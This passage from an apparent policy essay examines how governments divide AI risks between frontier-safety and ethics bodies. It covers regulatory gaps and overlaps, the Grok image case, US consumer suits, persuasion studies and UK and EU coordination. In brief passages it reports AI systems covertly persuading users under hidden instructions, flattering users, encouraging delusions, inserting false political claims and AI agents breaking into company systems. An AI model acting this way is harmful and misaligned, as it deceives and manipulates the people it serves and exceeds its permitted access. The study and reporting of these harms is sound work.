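More recent evidence comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which examined 684 American federal documents on AI, proposed or enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had identified which of 24 kinds of risk each document mentioned and whether it described measures against them in detail. The table shows the kinds closest to frontier risks, discrimination and misinformation. A document can appear in several rows.

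| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 32 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 13% | 25 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
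| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |

Frontier risks do not dominate these documents, and the text contains little evidence that talk of extinction has taken over American policy. More documents mention cyberattacks and weapons than discrimination, but the difference is modest. For each of these two risks, about 43% of the documents that mention it discuss it in detail. The risk closest to the extinction warnings, an AI that pursues its own goals, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination does.

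The most neglected risks fall in neither group. Only 38 documents mention environmental harm, and two of those describe detailed measures. Only 21 mention the concentration of power and unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and one of those describes detailed measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, a wider collection of more than 1,000 mostly American documents as of March 2026, gives a similar picture. Security flaws in AI systems appear in the most documents, followed by failures of governance and unreliable performance. Concentration of power, environmental harm and the devaluing of human work are again near the bottom.

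These counts come from a collection that mostly leaves out general laws, so they miss the Civil Rights Act, America's main protection against discrimination at work. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the language model tends to overstate coverage in texts with a lot of governance language.

The most important limitation is that the totals combine six years. Suppose 60 of the 87 documents on discrimination dated from before 2023, while most of those on cyberattacks dated from 2023 or later. The totals would hide that shift. Hung and colleagues compared risks and sectors of the economy, not trends over time, so their results neither support nor refute the distraction hypothesis.

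Older guidelines show at least that a document can cover both kinds of concern. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) classified 200 sets of principles and recommendations, nearly two-thirds of them from 2017 to 2019. About 47% dealt only with short-term problems, 52% with both short-term and long-term ones, and 2% only with long-term ones. The category for both was broad, since it included job losses and environmental damage as well as existential risk. Covering both was also easy, because 98% of the documents were guidelines with no legal force, and their writers could add a paragraph on extinction without removing one on bias.

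Competition for resources should be strongest in enforcement, where both groups of risks may be short of support. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The average score was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (the instrument ignores the risk) to 3 (it has both safeguards and enforcement). One person's scores are only a rough guide, but they suggest that much of the problem is a general lack of effective rules.

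Recent setbacks for work on discrimination also have explanations that don't involve concern about frontier AI. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closed its disparate-impact cases to carry out a presidential order, and Colorado replaced its algorithmic discrimination law before the law took effect.

Britain is a better example for the distraction hypothesis. In a single announcement, Peter Kyle told one institute to concentrate on security and not to focus on bias, so the two subjects could compete for the same staff. But his department said that bias had never been a priority there, and if hardly anyone was working on it, few people can have moved from bias to security. Records of what the staff worked on in 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence of whether they moved than the announcement is.

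### What a convincing test would measure

A good test would compare many institutions, some that took on more work on frontier risks and similar ones that did not. It would follow both groups for several years, before and after the change, and count the staff hours, hearings, grants or investigations they devoted to present harms.

Suppose researchers followed 20 regulators, ten of which received new duties on frontier AI. In those ten, the average number of staff working on discrimination by AI falls from 20 to 17. In the other ten, it falls from 20 to 19, perhaps because of general budget cuts. The estimated effect of the new duties is

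(17 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −2

If the first ten also gained an average of eight staff for frontier risks, they lost one person working on discrimination for every four people they added on frontier risks. This is a *displacement rate* of 2/8, or 0.25. A rate of 1 would mean that one discrimination post was lost for every frontier-risk post gained, a rate of 0 would mean no crowding out, and a negative rate would mean the two kinds of work were complements. The size of this rate matters more than whether it is above zero, although the distraction hypothesis is usually put as a yes-or-no question. A government could easily make up for the loss at a rate of 0.1, but at 0.9 it would have to choose between the two kinds of work.

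The comparison would mislead if the governments that created frontier duties already cared little about discrimination. Researchers could check this by also counting discrimination work unrelated to AI. If an agency dropped cases about biased interviews as well as biased software, the likely cause would be hostility to discrimination law or a general cut. If it dropped only the software cases while its engineers moved to frontier testing, crowding out would be a much better explanation.

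Sudden events would help test this because officials do not choose when they happen. When AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026, the EU's AI Office had to respond. Researchers could check its records to see whether the staff who handled the break-ins had been working on bias, other security matters or something unrelated to AI models. After a discrimination scandal, they could check whether frontier work lost staff.

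Any such test should also measure results, because the size of a team may not reflect how much it achieves. Losing two engineers to the frontier team may matter little to a bias team if the frontier team then gives it access to models it could never examine before. A bias team that keeps all its staff may still achieve less if nobody senior has time to read its reports. Researchers would need to count the models tested for bias, the problems found and how many of those the companies fixed.

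## Harms that fall between bodies or under several at once

Two bodies could each have all the staff they need and still miss the same harm, because neither has it in its remit. This is the main argument against dealing with frontier risks and present harms separately. Dividing the work can cause four kinds of trouble:

- A *gap*: nobody has the job of dealing with a harm, so nobody acts.
- An *overlap*: several bodies act on the same harm, perhaps inconsistently.
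- *Forum choice*: a company or government steers a matter to the body likely to treat it most kindly.
- A *shared cause*: one fault produces several harms, each body deals with its own, and none of them sees the whole fault.

Governments had these problems long before AI. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) quotes President Barack Obama's complaint that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. Fifteen federal agencies had a part in food safety. The Food and Drug Administration set standards for most foods, but the Department of Agriculture set them for meat, poultry and processed eggs. Congressional auditors found in 2008 that food safety oversight was inconsistent and poorly coordinated.

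Freeman and Rossi consider several explanations for such arrangements. Legislators may want a compromise, or may want to give some of the work to agencies their own committees oversee. Some arrangements arise by accident, as legislators add duties one at a time over many years and end up with a system that nobody would vote for as a whole. The remits of AI bodies have grown in much the same way.

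Overlap also has advantages. If the agency that regulates offshore drilling neglects its safety rules, the Coast Guard may still find a fault when it inspects the same rig. Two agencies may bring different expertise, and an industry has to spend more to win over both. Freeman and Rossi are more worried about severe fragmentation, where each agency handles part of a problem and none is responsible for the whole. This was the case in Britain before the banking failures of 2007, because nobody was responsible for monitoring debt across the financial system.

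American banking also offers an example of forum choice, because a bank could change its federal regulator by changing its type of licence. In March 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to a takeover, and Congress later abolished the regulator. AI companies can sometimes switch regulators by changing a product, though usually not by changing a licence.

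### Misinformation as a post and as an ability

Online-safety regulators treat misinformation as content and ask whether the platform handled a false post properly. In Britain, Ofcom, the communications regulator, does this under the Online Safety Act 2023. But the Act mostly concerns content that is illegal or harmful to children, and a false claim about immigration that an adult reads is usually neither. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader, because it requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate even where each post is lawful.

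AI safety institutes treat misinformation as a model capability, studying how strongly a model can change people's minds, regardless of who uses it or why. Britain's AI Security Institute studies this under the heading "human influence", and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks on the short list in the EU's Code of Practice.

Neither content moderation nor pre-release testing deals well with private chatbot conversations. There is no public post to remove, and no other reader can report what the chatbot says. An institute may have tested the model before release, but it does not see what the model tells millions of people afterwards. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed because the claims were out of place, but they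 might not have noticed if a chatbot had only favoured some sources over others.

### How persuasive, and how often?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders across four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

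The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. One group was made up of 87 people who had come through a tournament that began with 1,154. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The table shows how much further AI moved people's ratings than each group did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
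|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

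AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write messages as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

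Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation.

These results suggest that a testing institute should deal with persuasion. Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is in a laboratory before its release, and models differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. The British institute has taken up the subject. It funded Hackenburg's experiments and employs several of the researchers.

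However, the institute handles its evidence as a security body would. It does not share most of the transcripts with outsiders, partly because they contain personal data and partly because somebody could use them to train a more persuasive model. Both reasons are sensible, but the restriction would also apply to an online-safety regulator that wanted to know what kinds of falsehood had worked.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who were not paid to sit through an argument. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

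One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the changes were 1 percentage point and 21. The confidence interval for the first of these runs from −1.6 to +3.7, so the covert effect on that question may be nothing at all. (The 21 points can't be compared with the 4.6-point lead over debaters, which is a difference in average ratings, not in the share of people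 who support something.)

Covert persuasion had few chances to work, because the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered it. This rarity explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. Among people who did have a persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. One likely reason is that the chatbot mentioned the policy only in passing, with a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.

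A determined company could build a more persuasive chatbot, because Velez and colleagues kept their instructions deliberately restrained and did not retrain a model to be persuasive. However, they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, which should have made persuasion easier. Even with the restrained instructions, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

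This experiment suggests a different kind of body from the first, one that can check what a widely used chatbot is telling people. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits that would regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check its answers for a sudden political slant. An online-safety or consumer regulator could order these audits. An institute that examines a model before release could not detect an instruction the company adds six months later.

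The number of people a chatbot persuades is roughly the number it argues with multiplied by the share of them who change their minds, so either measurement alone can mislead. Suppose a country has 30 million voters. Chatbot A argues with one voter in 1,000 and changes the minds of 20% of them, so it persuades 6,000. Chatbot B argues with one voter in 20 and changes the minds of only 2% of them, but it persuades 30,000. A testing institute that measured only the share persuaded would worry about A. A regulator that knew only how often each chatbot talked about politics would worry about B, but could not tell whether the talk had any effect. Somebody has to combine the two numbers, but no institution has a clear duty to do so.

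### The sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, people used Grok to undress others in photographs without their consent and shared the results on X, Musk's social network. The research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok, posted between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, said Grok had produced sexualised images of children as well as adults.

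Several regulators responded. The table lists some of them, in the order in which they opened formal investigations.

| Body | Law | Investigation opened |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK Online Safety Act | 12 January |
| California's attorney general | State law, including on sexual images made without consent | 14 January |
| European Commission | EU Digital Services Act | 26 January |
| UK data protection regulator | UK data protection law | 3 February |
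| Ireland's data protection regulator | EU data protection law | 17 February |

Ofcom acted quickly for a regulator, contacting X on 5 January and opening its investigation a week later. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to an Ofcom update (2026). Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. A final judgement takes much longer, and *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request, confirms that Ofcom had not yet issued a notice that X had broken the law.

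The overlap seems to have been mostly useful. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that X had separate duties in Britain and the EU. The British Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, while the EU's requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of such content. X therefore had to answer similar questions several times, and the regulators may yet reach different conclusions. But a delay by one regulator would not have stopped the others. It's impossible to tell which regulator persuaded X to act, or whether bad publicity alone would have been enough.

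The Online Safety Act also left a gap, because the same picture could break its rules or fall outside them depending on which version of Grok somebody used to make it. Grok exists both as a separate assistant and as a version built into X, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and providers of pornography. A chatbot that makes a picture for one user in private may be none of these. Ofcom (2026) published an explanation of the Act's limits for AI chatbots on 3 February, alongside its update on X.

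A company could exploit this by moving an image tool from its social network to a separate app. This would change its regulator about as effectively as Countrywide's switch did, but without an application.

The data protection regulator's investigation partly fills the gap, because data protection law covers the use of people's personal data to make the images and applies to xAI as the developer as well as to X as the platform. The overlap between regulators provides a backup here, much like the Coast Guard's inspection of the drilling rig.

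The Grok case blurs the line between regulating content and regulating capability in two other ways. Ofcom is a content regulator, but SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that it is also checking whether X assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service. That is close to the question a safety institute asks before a model's release. The British government also plans to ban "nudification" tools, and Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, asks whether the ban would cover a system with many other uses. A ban limited to tools built for the purpose would miss Grok, while one covering every model capable of making such an image would become a rule about frontier AI.

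### American consumer law

The United States has no federal online-safety regulator like Ofcom and no general AI regulator, so much of the work has gone to officials who enforce consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot in fact encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

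In the same month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation had begun in the summer, and the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Before the end of October the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

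| Body | Law | Subject | First known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | State law | ChatGPT's safety for users | Lawsuit, June 2026 |
| FTC | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Safety incidents, safeguards and privacy | Investigation, summer 2026 |
| Eight more states | State law | ChatGPT's safety for users, especially children | Lawsuits, 14 October 2026 |

These cases fit neither group of AI risks neatly. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's delusions is not discriminating, and it isn't spreading misinformation in the usual sense. The harm is also far below the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. A body that works from a list of AI risks might have missed this harm. Consumer law uses general tests instead of a list: a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and unfair if it causes them substantial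 injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. An official can apply the same test to promises about children's safety and about keeping AI agents under control.

Consumer law protects customers, so it is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks into the computers of a company that never bought the agent. A deception case also requires a misleading statement or omission, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A court can also decide whether an advertisement was misleading without finding out why the model misbehaved.

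The separate cases could also produce inconsistent results. If nine states and the FTC each negotiate their own settlement, OpenAI could end up with ten sets of obligations for one chatbot. The EU's AI Office is also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI agents, which may well be among the incidents that interest the FTC. But state attorneys general don't take orders from the president, whose instructions can change federal enforcement, as they have for victims of workplace discrimination.

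### One cause and many small harms

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT agree with its users too readily. Suppose a company released a model with the same fault and did not notice. The model might tell a manager that a biased shortlist looked fair, tell a patient that it was sensible to stop taking a medicine, and tell a voter that a false rumour was true. An equality regulator would receive a few complaints about the shortlists, a health regulator would receive a few about the medical advice, and probably nobody would receive any about the rumours. Each regulator would see a small problem with no obvious explanation, and only the developer would be in a position to see that all three errors had the same cause.

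The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many small harms could add up to something far worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI might destroy civilisation. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is a sudden, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock, which it could once have survived, makes it collapse and it never recovers.

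Kasirzadeh treats society as a system of connected parts, including its economy, politics and armed forces. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and can grow on the way, as when one automated system acts on another's mistake. After enough damage, the whole system reaches a threshold beyond which a slight push causes a large, sudden change. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

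Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which several problems make each other harder to solve. Fabricated content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals enter homes through connected appliances, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Damage accumulates when a society suffers it faster than it can repair it. Suppose ten bodies each deal with one kind of disruption, and each disruption does one unit of damage a year. If the country can repair eight units a year, damage grows by two units a year and reaches 40 after two decades, which might be the point of collapse. If it can repair eleven units a year, nothing builds up. Each body would report the same small, steady harm in both cases, so none could tell from its own figures whether damage was accumulating.

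One objection is that this stretches the term "existential risk" too far. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. If anything that might contribute to a collapse counts as an existential risk, then unfair hiring, spam and unemployment could all qualify. Every campaign would then have a reason to adopt the term, and it would no longer help anyone decide what to do first.

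This is not very strong as a point about definitions, since a collapse that took thirty years would leave people no better off than one that took a day. Kasirzadeh also says that not all social risks have existential implications, and focuses on those that could affect whole systems.

The lack of evidence is a more serious weakness. Kasirzadeh does not address where the critical threshold lies, and without some idea of that, nobody can say which small harms to watch. The 2040 scenario also includes engineered diseases and attacks on power grids, which are already frontier risks, so it doesn't show that discrimination and misinformation could cause a collapse by themselves.

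She still identifies a real weakness in how governments have divided the subject. SB 53 counts deaths and damage only from a single incident, so harm that accumulates over many incidents never qualifies, however large the total. Even a government that doubts such harm will lead to collapse could want somebody to add it up, because a gradual loss of trust in elections would be serious in itself.

### Researchers who rarely work together

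Two studies have measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were within one community.

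Some of their other results make the divide look less dramatic. By their keyword measure, 51% of those researchers had done work touching both fields. They also stress that the connections between the communities depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of that concentration is a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

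Co-authorship also doesn't show when people read and use each other's work without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the 3,555 papers themselves, which were divided almost equally between the two fields. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. Papers that scored below 3 on both scales were categorized as "disengagement" and made up 95.4% of the total.

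Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement, but a paper can score low for other reasons. One on how to make image recognition more reliable, for example, may have no reason to discuss injustice. They checked 272 of the scores by hand, and their agreement with the model was only moderate until they read its reasons and revised some of their own judgements. A simpler measure is still fairly striking, since 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

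Only 163 papers did anything else. In 32 of them, researchers attacked the other field's approach, and in 59 they tried to build something the two fields could share. In the remaining 72, they put both fields' concerns side by side without examining where those concerns conflict, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call *compartmentalized coexistence*. At a conference, the equivalent would be parallel sessions with no exchange between them, or an agreement that one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment.

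Dividing AI risks among separate fields lets people who disagree deeply form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators without first settling their differences. But each field may reinvent what the other already knows, and people can mention the other side's concerns for appearance's sake and change nothing. The most serious drawback is that nobody may be responsible for problems that span the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. If separate teams handled toxicity and fairness, the toxicity team would record a success, while the fairness team might not know why its results had got worse.

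Research habits are only indirect evidence about regulators. Researchers can choose a subject and lose little by ignoring neighbouring fields, but regulators have legal duties, receive complaints from people who have never heard of the dispute, and can demand documents from companies. Ofcom and the data protection regulator, for example, opened investigations into the same images within about three weeks of each other.

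The divide could still reach regulators through the people they hire, the experts they consult and the tests they adopt. Roytburg and Miller argue that policy already mirrors it, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they think largely neglected bias. That criticism is a little unfair, because the 2025 edition did cover bias. But the next edition left the subject to other bodies, including the UN panel, and the panel gave it little space. This compartmentalized coexistence between two official bodies is better evidence about institutions than a count of co-authors.

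## Ways to connect separate bodies

Governments can make separate bodies share what they know without merging them. Freeman and Rossi describe four groups of tools that American agencies use when their work overlaps: duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules, and coordination by the president's staff. They think these tools often do more good than merging agencies, because each agency keeps its expertise. The tools differ most in who can make a reluctant agency take part.

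### How the four tools work

An agency with a duty to consult must ask another agency for its views before making a decision. American pesticide law contains a weak version of this duty and a stronger one. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers registering a pesticide, it "may consult" other agencies, which it could do even without this provision. When it writes general rules under the same law, it must ask the agriculture and health departments for their opinions. If they reply in writing within 30 days, the EPA must publish their comments and its own response. The EPA can still reject the advice, but it must give reasons, which a court can later examine.

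Sometimes an agency needs another's consent to act. The Interior Department can't issue rules on waste from coal mines until the EPA agrees to them. This gives the EPA a veto, and negotiations can take up a lot of staff time. Biber points out in *The More the Merrier* that an industry can then stop a decision by winning over only the agency with the veto, whereas it would have to win over both agencies if each could act alone.

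For AI, a duty to publish a reply looks more useful than a veto. If an AI safety institute sent an equality regulator a finding of bias, the regulator would have to reply publicly, but neither body could block the other.

Agencies can also sign a *memorandum of understanding*, which resembles a contract but generally can't be enforced in court. In 2005 the federal energy regulator and the futures regulator agreed on how the energy regulator could obtain trading data and who it could show the data to. Under a 1954 agreement, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission do not normally both take action against the same company over its prescription drug advertising.

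Agreements between agencies take little effort to draft, often running to fewer than ten pages, but they are also easy to neglect. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by long delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but it had little effect despite Congress's instruction, and companies went on applying to one agency after another. In 2009 nine agencies had to sign a new agreement, with clearer lead agencies, timetables and a single set of records.

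Joint rules connect agencies more closely. In 2009 American carmakers faced the prospect of three sets of standards: fuel economy rules from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), greenhouse gas rules from the EPA, and California's own. At President Obama's urging, the two federal agencies wrote their standards together. Their staff met regularly, often daily, and shared data and technical work. They also had to reconcile the laws they worked under, since NHTSA could let carmakers pay fines instead of complying and the EPA could not. The agencies created a separate path for small manufacturers, some of which had relied on paying the fines.

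Congressional auditors found that each agency had significant input into both sets of standards. This is the best evidence of success that Freeman and Rossi offer, but conditions were unusually good because the president wanted a deal and both agencies were regulating the same cars. Joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010. They take a lot of expert time, and if the agencies disagree, someone above them has to decide.

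In the United States, the president often coordinates agencies. The White House's regulatory office sends important draft rules to other agencies for comment, and Justice Department lawyers can settle disputes over which agency is in charge. The comments tend to come late, when the agency writing the rule may already have made up its mind. In 2012 this review did not cover independent agencies, but President Trump extended it to most of them in 2025. Central coordination is the most forceful of the tools, but it also lets a president make all the agencies neglect the same harm, as Trump's order on disparate impact did with several at once.

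Biber thinks researchers still know too little about when agencies cooperate without outside pressure. He suspects such cooperation depends partly on staff culture and on whether staff see the shared task as part of their mission. If so, security engineers and equality lawyers are among the least likely to cooperate unprompted, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

### Britain's voluntary forum and new Cabinet committee

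Britain relies heavily on voluntary cooperation. Its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) dates from July 2020 and has four members: Ofcom, the data protection regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA describes it as voluntary. The DRCF says it exists because digital technologies cross the boundaries between regulators' remits.

The members mostly share research and advice. The DRCF says they study new technologies together and plan how to recruit and train people with digital skills. Their plan for 2026/27 adds a shared research programme, a study of consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of measures for managing those risks (DRCF, 2026). In June the forum asked the public which risks consumers will tolerate in exchange for the benefits of AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer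 interest and AI*, 2026). It has also published lessons from its members' own use of generative AI (summarised in SCL, *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI*, 2026).

No member of the forum can force another to act. The two bodies that would matter most for bias in a frontier model, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, are not members, but the forum could invite them. Canada has a similar forum, set up in June 2023 to share information about digital markets. The country's Copyright Board joined it in 2024, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*.

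The DRCF's plans and publications show that its members work together, but not whether they deal with harms any sooner as a result. Cooperation may have helped two members, Ofcom and the data protection regulator, investigate the Grok images quickly. But each had its own legal reasons to act, and the images were widely reported, so both might have acted as quickly without the DRCF. Better evidence would be a case in which one member noticed a problem that the others had missed, and another member acted on it.

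Ministers have more power to force cooperation. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the committee is meant to take advantage of AI's opportunities while managing it safely. In a Cabinet committee, ministers from different departments settle disputes and take decisions that bind the whole government. Burnham can therefore make a department act, which nobody in the DRCF can do. Running the committee mainly requires ministers' time. It can't tell an independent regulator how to decide a case, and it would need legislation to compel an AI company to hand over a model.

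The committee could decide who, if anyone, should test frontier models for bias, a question left open since 2025, when a minister told AISI not to focus on bias. There is little sign yet that the committee will do so. The announcement was mostly about loss of control and cyberattacks, and it named no members other than Burnham. Bias may never come up if the minister responsible for equality has no seat.

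Britain has several other new arrangements to coordinate. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers pressed the government in July over its decision to disband DSIT, the department AISI had belonged to. Two days later the government announced an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a House of Commons committee that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond to AI.

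The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) finds that no single approach is enough and suggests five that might be needed together, including specific rules for known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, and a set of digital rights. It asks the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws will work together. To do so, officials would have to decide which bodies pass findings to which others, something Britain has so far left mostly to goodwill.

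### Who tells whom under the EU's AI Act

The EU has put more of these connections into law. Each member state has a representative on the European AI Board, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board compares national practices and gives advice, but it can't give orders to companies or authorities. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat on a separate advisory forum.

National bodies do most of the detailed work. *Market surveillance authorities* check AI products and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. The Act also lets the bodies that enforce fundamental rights in each country, such as equality regulators, obtain the documents that companies must keep on high-risk systems. If the documents don't show whether a system has broken discrimination law, the rights body can ask a market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test. The table shows the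 main routes that information can take.

| Who has the information | Who receives it | What passes | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a high-risk system | Rights body | Documents the Act requires | A request that the body's work makes necessary |
| Market surveillance authority | Rights body | News of a serious incident involving a breach of rights law | The company's report of the incident |
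| AI Office | Market surveillance authority | Information about a general-purpose model, within 30 days | The authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it |
| AI Office | National authority | A decision on whether to act, within four months | A request about a system that only the office supervises |
| Independent scientific panel | AI Office | A warning about a model | The panel suspects a systemic risk |

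Nothing directly requires the AI Office to tell an equality regulator about bias it has found in a model. The regulator could still learn of the bias indirectly if a market surveillance authority were already investigating a product built on the model, asked the office for help, and then passed on what it learned. But this requires someone to suspect the product already, and early testing is meant to find problems before anyone does.

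The Digital Omnibus changed some of these routes by making the AI Office the only supervisor of many systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The same officials now supervise both the product and the model, so they are more likely to notice a shared fault. But a national authority with a complaint about such a system depends on the office to act, which is why the four-month deadline matters.

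The Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 also called for rights bodies to request documents from the market surveillance authority instead of the company. The authority would have to obtain any documents it did not already hold, and both would have to help each other. Companies would get fewer separate requests, and a small equality regulator would have a technically skilled partner. But the regulator would depend on an intermediary that may be slow or have other priorities.

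It is too early to judge the results, because the AI Office's enforcement powers are new and the postponed rules for high-risk uses have not taken effect. Until those rules apply, an equality regulator's right to see a company's documents is of little use, because the company does not have to write most of them.

### Three ways to divide the work

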